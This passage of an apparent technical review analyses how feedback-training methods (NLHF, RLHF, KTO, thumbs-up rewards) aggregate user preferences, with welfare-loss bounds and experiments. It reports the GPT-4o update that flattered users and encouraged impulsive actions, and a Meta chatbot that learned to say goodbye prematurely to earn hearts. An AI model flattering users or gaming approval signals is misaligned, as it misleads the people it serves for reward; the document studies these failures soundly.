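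Alipour and Goyal leave open how well the best deterministic rule can do if it may use the answers in full detail. The distinction between deterministic and randomised rules then becomes less clear, because noisy answers are themselves a source of randomness. A rule could compute the maximal lottery from most of the raters' answers and use the remaining answers to draw an option from it. The rule would count as deterministic, since identical data always produce the same choice, but with enough raters its average welfare would match the lottery's.

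Randomising does not fix a poor rule either. *Random dictator* picks a rater at random and returns that person's favourite output. Suppose 99 equal groups each value a different output at 1 and everyone values a hundredth output at 0.9. With nearly noise-free answers, random dictator almost always returns an output that only one group likes, when the hundredth output would give about 89 times as much welfare. Alipour and Goyal prove that this ratio can approach $m$ for large $\beta$, while Borda and Copeland have guarantees that do not depend on $m$.

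In this model, the choice between a reasonable deterministic rule and a lottery matters less than using the whole pattern of comparisons. However, the guarantees depend on noise, and all of them become infinite as $\beta$ grows without limit. A uniformly random pick never loses more than a factor of $m$, so it has a better worst case than NLHF once $\beta$ exceeds about $2m$.

### Limited drift from the reference policy

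In practice developers do not let feedback training move a model arbitrarily far. They keep it close to a *reference policy*, the model before feedback training, because a model that drifts too far may exploit errors in the reward. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)},$$

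where $\pi(x)$ is the trained model's probability of producing $x$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ the reference policy's. Always returning an output that the reference policy produces half the time costs $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the reference policy produces an output once in a million tries, always returning it costs 13.8.

Gölz and colleagues set a limit on this divergence and compare the trained model with the best policy within the limit. NLHF keeps its guarantee of $L/\ell$ for any reference policy and any limit. The proof is the same as before, except that both players must stay within the limit. The opponent may still choose the best permitted policy, and NLHF wins at least half the time against it.

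RLHF does much worse because its loss can grow exponentially in $\beta$. The following example is a version of the paper's construction for $\beta = 5$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of raters | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Win rate against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | 50% |

C is by far the best output, and RLHF without a limit on drift would produce it. But suppose the drift limit is $\ln 2$, and the reference policy produces A and B about equally often and C almost never. The trained model can then produce A and B in any proportion, but can produce C only rarely. Raters prefer A to B 71% of the time, so a model trained with NLHF nearly always produces A.

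RLHF may return B. Suppose the designer drew 99% of the outputs for comparison from C, perhaps because another model wrote them. A's and B's Borda scores then depend almost entirely on how they do against C. Both lose badly, but B does slightly better because the minority always prefers it. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, and RLHF loses a factor of about 6.5 relative to the best permitted policy. When the minority's size is chosen to maximise the loss, similar constructions lose a factor of up to 8.7 at $\beta = 5$ and about 640 at $\beta = 10$.

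The loss here arises because the reward fits the comparisons with C well but misrepresents the rare comparison between A and B, the only one that matters within the limit. It does not come from a lack of randomness. Comparing outputs that the model is likely to produce would avoid the problem in this example. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much RLHF can lose when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. They know only the lower bound of about $\beta$ for that case, so the exponential loss is evidence against training on mismatched data more than against RLHF in general.

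The results above assume that the two outputs in each comparison are drawn independently. If some pairs appear together more often than independent draws would produce, RLHF's loss has no upper bound for any $\beta$, while NLHF's guarantee is unchanged. Gölz and colleagues point out that the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of model to users' comparisons of chatbots, and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. In the worst case, its top-ranked chatbot could therefore be far less useful on average than another on the list.

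Developers usually penalise drift in the training objective instead of setting a hard limit on it. NLHF's guarantee still holds when the trained model is compared with policies that drift no further than it did, but it doesn't cover outputs that would require more drift. In the example above, NLHF does as well as any permitted policy but provides only a fifth of C's welfare.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups of users

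NLHF's guarantee applies to the average over all users. If 90% of users value only output A and 10% value only B, the maximal lottery always returns A. That is the best choice for the population as a whole, but the 10% get no value from it.

A chatbot often has some information about its user, such as saved settings or instructions, and can respond differently to different people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* to extend the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance. If the groups do not overlap, the designer can run NLHF separately for each. Overlapping groups are harder because a user who is both a beginner and a programmer belongs to two groups but receives one answer. Training separately for every combination of groups would split the data too finely, since 20 groups can produce about a million of them.

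Their algorithm keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. Each user receives a draw from a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the lottery and weight of every group that contains the rater, and the final policy is the average over all rounds. With enough comparisons, no fixed lottery within the drift limit can beat this policy by more than a small margin in any group. The linearisation argument then gives each group the factor $L/\ell$, or about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$, relative to the best fixed lottery for that group. Brodkey and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee a better factor, because the information about users may be unrelated to what they value.

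The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to a group's share of the population. The proven error terms are large. With four outputs, ten groups and a million comparisons on a single prompt, the formula guarantees a group containing 10% of users at least 1/2.5 of its best welfare, minus about 0.06, with 95% confidence. This assumes $\beta = 5$ and a procedure that draws one output in each comparison from the current policy. The algorithm lowered the loss in experiments with far fewer comparisons, so the actual error is probably smaller.

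A sharper result applies to groups whose members largely agree. Let $W^*$ be the group's average utility under its best fixed lottery, and let $R$ be the additional utility its members would get on average if each received their own favourite output. With enough data, the group's welfare is at least

$$W^* - \Big(\frac{L}{\ell}-1\Big)R.$$

If $W^* = 0.80$ and $R = 0.02$, the guarantee at $\beta = 5$ is about 0.77, a loss of 4%. The bound also holds for ordinary NLHF, with the whole population as the only group. The full loss of 2.5 therefore requires the kind of disagreement in the minority example, where $R$ is 0.019 and the best output's welfare is only 0.048.

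Serving different lotteries to different users can also achieve a higher average utility than any single lottery. Suppose half the users value only A and the other half only B. Every fixed lottery over A and B then has an average utility of 0.5, the same as always serving A or always serving B. A policy that knows which half a user belongs to can give everyone their favourite, which doubles the average to 1.

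## How training on thumbs-up data turns approvals into a model's outputs

Each user sees one chatbot output and labels it without comparing it with others, so the data resemble threshold approvals with most of the ballot missing. A developer usually fits a reward model that predicts these labels, then trains the chatbot to produce outputs with high predicted approval. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that the loss function in this kind of training acts as an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it as one. For thumbs-up data, the rule is close to approval voting. Whether it behaves like a deterministic rule or a lottery depends on how hard the developer optimises.

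### From button presses to an approval rate

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a response, and about 0.1% of responses receive one. The researchers took a million responses, labelled each 1 if it had a heart and 0 if not, and trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation.

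Such a classifier estimates an approval rate. Suppose a share $p$ of users would approve an output and the classifier predicts $q$. Its average loss is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=p$. With enough data, the output with the highest reward is therefore the most-approved one.

Because hearts are rare, Han and colleagues over-represented them until they made up 10% of the training data. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, which raises the scores without changing their order. An output with a true rate of 0.1% scores 10%, and one with a rate of 0.2% scores 18%.

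A label of 0 also covers users who liked the answer but never press buttons. If such users are equally common for every output, they lower all the counts by the same proportion and do no harm. But people often give a heart to close a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

The researchers trained the chatbot on the highest-scoring of four sampled responses to each prompt, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. They combined this with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

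| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in live tests | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The training increased the rewarded behaviour. At the highest weight, though, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every turn to users who had not finished talking.

### Training directly on the labels

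A developer can also skip the reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method for doing this with single labels, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

For an output $x$, let $r(x)=\ln(\pi(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x))$ measure how far training has raised its probability above the reference policy's. The reference point $z$ is the average of $r$ over the model's own outputs, which equals the KL divergence from the reference policy. A thumbs-up on $x$ adds $c_+\,\sigma(\gamma(r(x)-z))$ to the objective and a thumbs-down adds $c_-\,\sigma(\gamma(z-r(x)))$, where $c_+$ and $c_-$ are weights and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the gain levels off. Since $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$, a label on an output with approval rate $p$ adds on average

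$$\big[\,p\,c_+-(1-p)\,c_-\big]\;\sigma\big(\gamma(r(x)-z)\big)+\text{constant}.$$

With equal weights, the bracket is positive when more than half the raters approve, so KTO pushes up the outputs with majority approval and pushes down the others. If approvals are rare, it would push down nearly everything, so Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the positive labels a total weight of 1 to 1.5 times that of the negative ones. At a ratio of 1, KTO pushes up the outputs with above-average approval rates for the dataset.

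KTO leaves some probability on less-approved outputs because $\sigma$ levels off. Suppose the reference policy produces two outputs equally often, and raters label them equally often, approving one 90% of the time and the other 60%. With equal weights and $\gamma=1$, the trained model's probabilities for the two outputs settle at about 92% and 8%.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it learned from coarser data. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it on comparisons they had split into separate good and bad examples. On one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still matched or beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples.

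In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) treat the chatbot as a classifier of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, with a score proportional to $r(x)$, and prove that the classifier's loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. They also correct for a mismatch between the prompts that receive each label, which comparison data avoid. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, most thumbs-up labels come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from coding prompts. Their method therefore gives more weight to thumbs-down labels on prompts that resemble those with thumbs-up labels.

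Later work mostly adapts these two methods. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) modifies KTO and other objectives so that training on previously collected data can match training on fresh samples, at up to six times the speed. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to models that do not generate text word by word, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses single labels to adapt a model to individual users. *ToolRec* (2026) trains the query suggestions of an on-device assistant on clicks. It counts an unclicked suggestion strongly against the model only if both the user's behaviour and a separate measure of usefulness indicate that the suggestion was poor, which is sensible because users may not click for many reasons.

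### Thumbs data at Meta and OpenAI

Another team at Meta used reactions more cautiously. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 versions of the models behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict several user signals, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued the conversation. Because these signals are noisy, they based the main reward on comparisons by trained annotators. They used only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, and only to select sampled responses for further training. They say it is an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning.

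The better-controlled reward still had limits. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user prompts according to the reward model, a higher win rate than any successful version had, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In live tests, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including the handling of memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had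 kept sycophancy in check. The thumbs data were therefore one contributing cause, and probably not the only one.

The usual checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations looked good but did not measure sycophancy, and users in small live tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive tests. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

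The distortion bounds assume that an approved output is worth at least $\tau$ to the rater, so they do not cover cases where users approve an answer that is worth less than that to them. Suppose all users approve a flattering answer and only 30% approve an honest one, although over the following month the honest answer is worth 0.6 to every user and the flattering one 0.1. Choosing by approvals then loses a factor of 6, even though the users' interests do not conflict. More rating levels would not help, because the flattering answer would also get more stars.

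Even if every thumbs-up perfectly reflected long-run benefit, there would still be a welfare loss, because a thumbs-up doesn't show how large the benefit was. Fixing the GPT-4o failure requires evidence about what happens to users later. Han and colleagues found that a thumbs-up rate 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 5% higher odds of the user being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people also return to things that do them no good.

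### The trained model as a lottery

Without any restraint, optimisation for predicted approval ends with the model always returning the most-approved output, which is the deterministic rule. Now include a drift penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence, which *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes as a common addition to the objective. Write $R(x)$ for the reward. The penalised objective can be rearranged as

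$$\sum_x \pi(x)R(x)-\lambda D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;=\;\lambda\ln Z-\lambda D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Training with a penalty therefore produces a lottery over outputs.

The penalty determines how strongly this lottery favours the approval winner. In the following example, the reward is the approval rate and the reference policy favours the least-approved output.

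| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Reference policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Trained model, $\lambda=1$ | 12% | 31% | 57% |
| Trained model, $\lambda=0.1$ | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Trained model, $\lambda=0.05$ | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| Trained model, $\lambda=0.01$ | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability, so minor errors in aggregation become major ones in the model's behaviour. At $\lambda=0.01$, an approval rate of 60% instead of 50% is enough to give A nearly all the probability.

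The scale of the reward matters as much as the penalty. Take two outputs that receive hearts 0.2% and 0.1% of the time, with $\lambda=0.1$. If the reward is the approval rate itself, training multiplies the first output's probability relative to the second by 1.01. Hearts are over-represented in Han and colleagues' data, which raises the scores to 18% and 10% and the multiplier to 2.3. If the designer instead uses the logarithm of the odds, which a classifier computes internally, the multiplier is about 1,000. All three rewards rank the outputs identically, so a deterministic rule would choose the same output under each.

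The half-and-half rule's $2\sqrt{m}$ guarantee does not carry over to the lottery $\pi^*$, which is a different rule. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over 100 outputs and all raters put their whole point on the same output. At $\lambda=1$, the trained model returns that output only 2.7% of the time and loses a factor of 37 in welfare, whereas the half-and-half rule loses less than a factor of 2. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the model approaches always returning the approval winner, a rule that has no guarantee at the half-and-half rule's threshold of 0.1.

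An intermediate penalty can do well, but the reference policy may still keep a widely approved output rare. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, training can raise one output's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An output that the reference policy produces one time in a million then reaches a probability of about 2%, even if every rater approves it and no other output.

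### What mixing with the reference policy guarantees

A developer who wants a provable guarantee can answer half of all requests with the most-approved output $w$ and the other half with a draw from the reference policy. Let $\rho$ be the average utility per rater of a draw from the reference policy. Since utilities are not negative, this mixture's average utility is at least $\rho/2$.

The proof of the half-and-half guarantee needs only one change. With a common threshold $\tau$, the average utility of $w$ is still at least $\tau(\overline{u}(x^*)-\tau)$, where $x^*$ is again the best output. The mixture therefore provides at least

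$$\frac{\tau}{2}\big(\overline{u}(x^*)-\tau\big)+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

At $\tau=\sqrt{\rho}$, the terms without $\overline{u}(x^*)$ cancel, and the loss is at most $2/\sqrt{\rho}$. Latifian and colleagues' bound is the special case where the pick is uniform and utilities have unit-sum normalisation, which gives $\rho=1/m$.

If the reference policy draws from the same list, the best output is worth at least $\rho$ on average. The earlier proof then gives a bound of $4/\rho$ for a deterministic rule with a threshold of $\rho/2$. Drawing from the reference policy every time loses at most a factor of $1/\rho$, because no utility exceeds 1.

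| Average utility $\rho$ of a reference draw | Number of outputs at which a uniform pick is worth as much | Most-approved output | Reference policy alone | Half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The bound therefore depends on the reference policy's quality instead of the number of outputs. With 10,000 candidates, a uniform pick gives a bound of 200. If most of the candidates are poor and the reference policy rarely produces them, its outputs may have an average utility of 0.04, and the bound falls to 10. The proof requires only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so it also works without normalisation. In that setting, no lottery over an arbitrary list can guarantee better than a factor of $m$, but randomising helps again if the reference policy is known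 to be reasonably good.

The guarantee is worse than the uniform pick's if the reference policy concentrates on outputs of little value, as it could if the model before feedback training nearly always gives the same useless refusal. For 100 outputs and $\rho=0.0001$, the bound is 200, compared with 20 for the uniform pick. There is also nothing to gain if the $m$ candidates are samples from the reference policy, because a uniform pick then reproduces that policy. The uniform pick and the reference policy differ when the list includes outputs of other models, as Nie and colleagues' lists do, or when the designer has merged duplicate answers.

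Nobody measures $\rho$ directly, but ratings of reference draws give a lower bound on it, because a policy with an approval rate of $\alpha$ is worth at least $\tau\alpha$ on average. With a thumbs-up button whose threshold each user sets privately, a similar bound holds without $\tau$. The mixture's loss factor is then at most twice the smaller of the earlier $b/a$ for the approval count and the loss factor of the reference policy alone.

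### Randomising only when approvals are scarce

The reports show when the coin toss is useful. If a share $A$ of raters approves the winner, its average utility is at least $\tau A$. No other output has more approvals, so none can have an average utility above $A+(1-A)\tau$. With $\tau=0.2$ and $\rho=0.04$, if 60% approve the winner, always returning it loses at most a factor of 5.7, and the half-and-half mixture loses at most a factor of 8.5. If only 0.1% approve it, the bounds are about 1,000 for always returning the winner and 10 for the mixture.

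A designer can therefore replace the coin toss with a condition. The rule returns the most-approved output if at least a share $\sqrt{\rho}$ of the raters approves it, and draws from the reference policy otherwise. At a threshold of $\tau=\sqrt{\rho}$, the guarantee becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{\rho}+(1-\sqrt{\rho})\sqrt{\rho}}{\rho}\;=\;\frac{2}{\sqrt{\rho}}-1,$$

slightly better than with the coin. With a uniform pick instead of the reference policy, the same argument gives $2\sqrt{m}-1$ under unit-sum normalisation, or 19 for 100 outputs. The rule remains randomised, but never ignores a popular output.

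Nie and colleagues use a filter with a similar structure. For each prompt, they sample several responses and add the highest-scoring one to the training data only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Prompts with no response above the threshold are left out, but training on the rest can still change the model's answers to them, so the resemblance is only partial.

The coin toss keeps one advantage. Its floor of $\rho/2$ does not depend on the approvals, so it holds even if they are misleading. In the earlier example of the flattering answer, suppose the reference policy always gives the honest answer. The conditional rule returns the flattering answer every time, for an average benefit of 0.1. The coin toss returns each answer half the time, for an average of 0.35. The half of users who get flattery still do poorly, but the coin toss limits how far bad feedback can lower the average.

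A drift penalty also guarantees a minimum level of welfare, though usually a much lower one. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ gives each output at least $e^{-1/\lambda}$ times its reference probability. The trained model therefore keeps at least 37% of the reference policy's welfare at $\lambda=1$, but the guarantee falls to 0.005% at $\lambda=0.1$.

### Whether a deployed model should randomise

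A chatbot normally already samples its answers at random, so the practical choice is how much probability to leave on outputs other than the one that appears best.

Good and bad draws average out almost completely for a widely used model. Across a million independent requests with utilities between 0 and 1, the standard error of the mean is at most 0.0005. A company that cares about total welfare can therefore treat the expected value as the actual result.

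Some randomness also counteracts the narrowing of outputs. Halpern and colleagues recount a standard criticism that rules rewarding broad acceptability favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. If a model always returns the approval winner, users also have no chance to rate other outputs, so a mistake in the early data can become permanent. If 5% of a million requests go to the reference policy, an output it produces 1% of the time still appears about 500 times.

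Random rules can also be harder to manipulate. If 50.5% of raters favour output A and 49.5% favour B, an organised 1% switching from A to B makes a rule that returns the output with the most votes change from always returning A to always returning B. Under the random-dictator rule, which returns the favourite of a randomly drawn rater, the same switch raises the probability of B by only one percentage point. Nobody can gain by naming a false favourite, because a rater's report matters only when that rater is drawn.

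Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that random dictatorship does not require a separate model for each person. For choices between two responses, and assuming utilities are linear in known features, a single model that answers at random with the right probabilities can give every participant the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the designer likes. They also find that standard reward learning from comparisons has the same expected effect if answers are noise-free and every participant is equally likely to label any query. This holds if the model samples with the fitted probabilities, but not if it goes on to maximise the reward.

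Resisting manipulation reduces welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the improvement over a coin flip between the two responses, and prove that the best policy's welfare can exceed random dictatorship's by an unbounded factor. A large majority with a weak preference can cancel almost all the gain of a small group that cares intensely. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and preferences over chatbot responses. But some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data did worse under random dictatorship than under a coin flip. Guaranteeing each person a minimum welfare removed these cases but lowered average welfare.

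The half-and-half mixture is only partly resistant to manipulation. Organised users can still control the half of the answers chosen by approvals, but they cannot affect the other half.

One objection to randomising is that its benefits are averages. A person who asks about a drug dose and gets a bad draw gains nothing from the good answers that strangers receive. People also expect the same reply when they ask the same question twice, and colleagues who compare answers may lose trust in a system that gives them different ones. The theory also assumes that the worst output has utility 0. A harmful answer has negative utility, and then even the floor of $\rho/2$ can fail.

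The choice of lottery greatly affects the risk of harm. Suppose one of 100 candidate outputs is dangerous and the most-approved one is safe. If half of a million requests get a candidate picked uniformly at random, 5,000 users receive the dangerous output. If that half instead goes to a reference policy that produces the dangerous output once in 10,000 tries, 50 users receive it. Sending only 5% of requests to the reference policy lowers the number to 5. A developer can reduce it further by drawing only from outputs that have passed a safety check, or by using the previously deployed model as the reference policy. With a safety check, the guarantee compares the mixture with the best output that passes, which is the comparison a developer should want.

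Putting less weight on the reference policy keeps less of the protection. The earlier formula for mixing weights still applies, with $1/\rho$ in place of $m$. For $\rho=0.04$, lowering the weight from 50% to 5% raises the worst-case loss from 10 to about 23, if the designer also lowers the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.05. The same change in weight reduces the welfare guaranteed even if approvals are misleading, from half of the reference policy's welfare to a twentieth.

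Consistency is easier to restore. The system can make one draw per user and question and store it, so that each person always gets the same answer but answers still vary between people. This leaves expected welfare unchanged, but a user with a bad draw cannot escape it by asking again, so a button for requesting another answer should trigger a new draw. Where the screen has room, showing both candidate answers avoids the need for a draw.

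One person bears each bad draw, and no technical fix can change that. How much this matters depends on the question. A bad draw for a birthday poem wastes a few seconds, and variety has some value of its own. When the question is about a drug dose, a developer would do better to rely on expert checks than on approvals or chance.

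## Losses measured on real ratings, and the value of richer feedback

In experiments that start from real votes or ratings, rules that use the feedback lost from about 2% to about a quarter of the best possible welfare, much less than the worst-case bounds allow. These results depend partly on how the researchers filled in information missing from the data.

### Votes on ten projects in Boston

Benadè and colleagues compared several kinds of ballot using two budgeting votes in Boston. In 2015, about 2,600 voters approved their four favourites among ten projects. In 2016, 4,430 voters each picked the set of projects they thought best within the budget. Neither vote recorded utilities, so the researchers took groups of five to ten voters and generated random utilities for each person that summed to one and were consistent with their real vote. From these, they worked out how each person would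 have filled in each kind of ballot.

For each ballot type, a deterministic rule chose the set of projects with the smallest worst-case loss given the ballots. This rule lost only 2–3% of welfare on average. Threshold approvals lost the least. Rankings lost slightly more, and the difference was statistically significant.

Lotteries designed to minimise the worst-case loss generally did worse on average, and among them rankings beat threshold approvals. The lotteries' worse average results are unsurprising, because a lottery's expected welfare is an average over the options it mixes. If the designer knows how utilities are distributed, always choosing the best of these options does at least as well. Of all ten methods, the largest average loss came from one already used in real elections, in which each voter approves four projects and the most-approved projects are funded until the money runs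 out.

The experiment slightly favours threshold approvals because the researchers tuned the threshold on separate votes, though a city could do the same. A more serious limitation is that they invented the strength of every preference by drawing it independently at random. Such draws seldom produce the intense minorities behind the worst cases, so the 2–3% figure is weak evidence about those cases.

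### Coffees and answers about the sky

Brodkey and colleagues used numerical ratings as utilities. In a public tasting, 3,369 people rated the same four coffees. The researchers simulated one noise-free comparison per person, trained on these comparisons, and measured welfare with held-out people's ratings.

The researchers repeated the experiment with AI outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. The table gives the average loss of whichever group did worst.

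| Loss factor for the worst-off group | Four coffees | Six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniformly random pick | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The theory gives no guarantee when comparisons are noise-free, but on average no group lost more than about a quarter of its best welfare under NLHF. At a response sharpness of $\beta = 4$, the theory guarantees that each group loses at most a factor of about 2.07, given enough data. The groupwise algorithm's measured loss factors at this sharpness were 1.09 and 1.06.

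The random pick beat NLHF on the coffees because training for the whole population raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The random pick did badly on the answers, where two of the six were factually wrong and together received a third of the probability.

The ratios were also kept down by limiting each policy's drift from a uniform random choice to 0.5. Under this limit, no policy can give one coffee more than about 73% of the probability, or one answer more than about 61%, so even the best permitted policy has to randomise. A deterministic rule, which always picks a single option, could have lost more.

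These experiments test comparisons, but one could test approvals on the same data by marking each rating as above or below a threshold, choosing the option with the most approvals, and computing its welfare from the original ratings. Boutilier and colleagues came close to such a test using people's ratings of jokes, where the loss from counting each person's three favourites averaged about 1%.

### Asking how much an improvement is worth

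A designer can also ask raters directly how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five labelers, across more than 25,000 pairs of responses, how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The labelers reported informally that this took 6–10% longer than picking the better response.

The method fits a reward $r$ to the stated amounts $w_i$ by minimising

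$$\sum_i \big(r(y_i') - r(y_i) - w_i\big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the amount offered for getting $y_i'$ instead of $y_i$. Whitfill and Slocum built a version of DPO on this objective. On held-out pairs its squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than that of ordinary DPO. Some of this reduction may only reflect units, because ordinary DPO never saw an amount of money.

Having raters state how much they would offer for their preferred output would resolve the report's first example, in which six raters slightly prefer A to B and four strongly prefer B. The six would offer 0.04 each for A, and the four would offer 0.94 each for B. The total offered for B would exceed the total for A by 4 × 0.94 − 6 × 0.04 = 3.52, which equals the difference in welfare.

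Whitfill and Slocum, however, divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation to make the scales comparable. This preserves which prompts matter most to each person but removes differences in how much people care overall. If the six cared this little about every prompt, the division would enlarge their offers to the same size as everyone else's, and A would win again. Without the division, people with more money to spend could count for more. Nobody actually paid these amounts, so labelers may have overstated them, but the division corrects for anyone who overstated every offer by the same factor.

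Three experiments tested whether the amounts improve training. In one, labelers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured a model the labeler liked at least as well in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% for training on amounts and 33.3% for DPO.

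Another experiment used an existing reward model to label the data without noise. Training on the exact differences in reward gave a 7-billion-parameter model a 50% higher average reward than training only on which response had the higher reward. It also did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. People's judgments of how much better one response is contain errors, so this result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit.

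The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the labelers' real answers.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount offered | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

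The two models were about equally likely to favour the better response, but the one trained on amounts did better where labelers cared more and worse on style, which is the right trade-off if the goal is welfare. Both models were weak, and the benchmark gain was more than half in relative terms but only about two percentage points.

### Good answers that lose comparisons

Comparisons don't record strength of preference, even if one person makes all of them. Suppose a model can answer ten questions either quickly or carefully. A quick answer is worth 1 on nine of the questions and 0 on the tenth, where it is wrong. A careful answer is worth 0.95 on all ten, because it is right but longer. Careful answers total 9.5 and quick ones 9, but careful answers lose nine of the ten comparisons. With an approval threshold of 0.5, careful answers would get 10 approvals and quick ones 9.

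*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) derives a general bound from cases like this. It treats questions as voters and the answering strategies a model learned before feedback training as candidates. If there are far more questions than the model has strategies or ways of telling questions apart, even unlimited noise-free comparisons can leave it worse than the best trainable model by a factor of order $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of strategies. This is the same order as for full rankings and randomised rules, and it arises even when all raters agree.

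A small experiment used 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one of which included checking or revising earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the more direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. That choice is reasonable for any single pair, since both answers are right. But training on these preferences does harm by removing the trained model's habit of checking, even on questions where it would have caught an error.

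They suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is much better, which makes a comparison behave more like a threshold. Another remedy is to add some numerical judgments. They cite an earlier voting result that achieves a constant loss using rankings plus some numerical values from each voter, where the number of values grows like $(\log s)^2$. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, that is about 177 values for 10,000 options, far fewer than asking for all of them. For 100 options it is about 44, and a designer might as well ask for all 100.

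### Asking the same person again

Repeating a noisy comparison with the same rater shows how strong the rater's preference is. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many repetitions are enough to rank options by average utility.

Two answers from each rater are no better than one for deciding which side cares more. In the minority example at $\beta = 5$, 4.8% of raters love output $a$ and the others slightly prefer everything else. If each rater compares $a$ with another output twice, 26.2% pick $a$ both times and 26.2% reject it both times. If all the preferences are reversed, so that the small group strongly dislikes $a$ and the majority slightly likes it, these percentages stay the same, even though $a$ is now the worse output.

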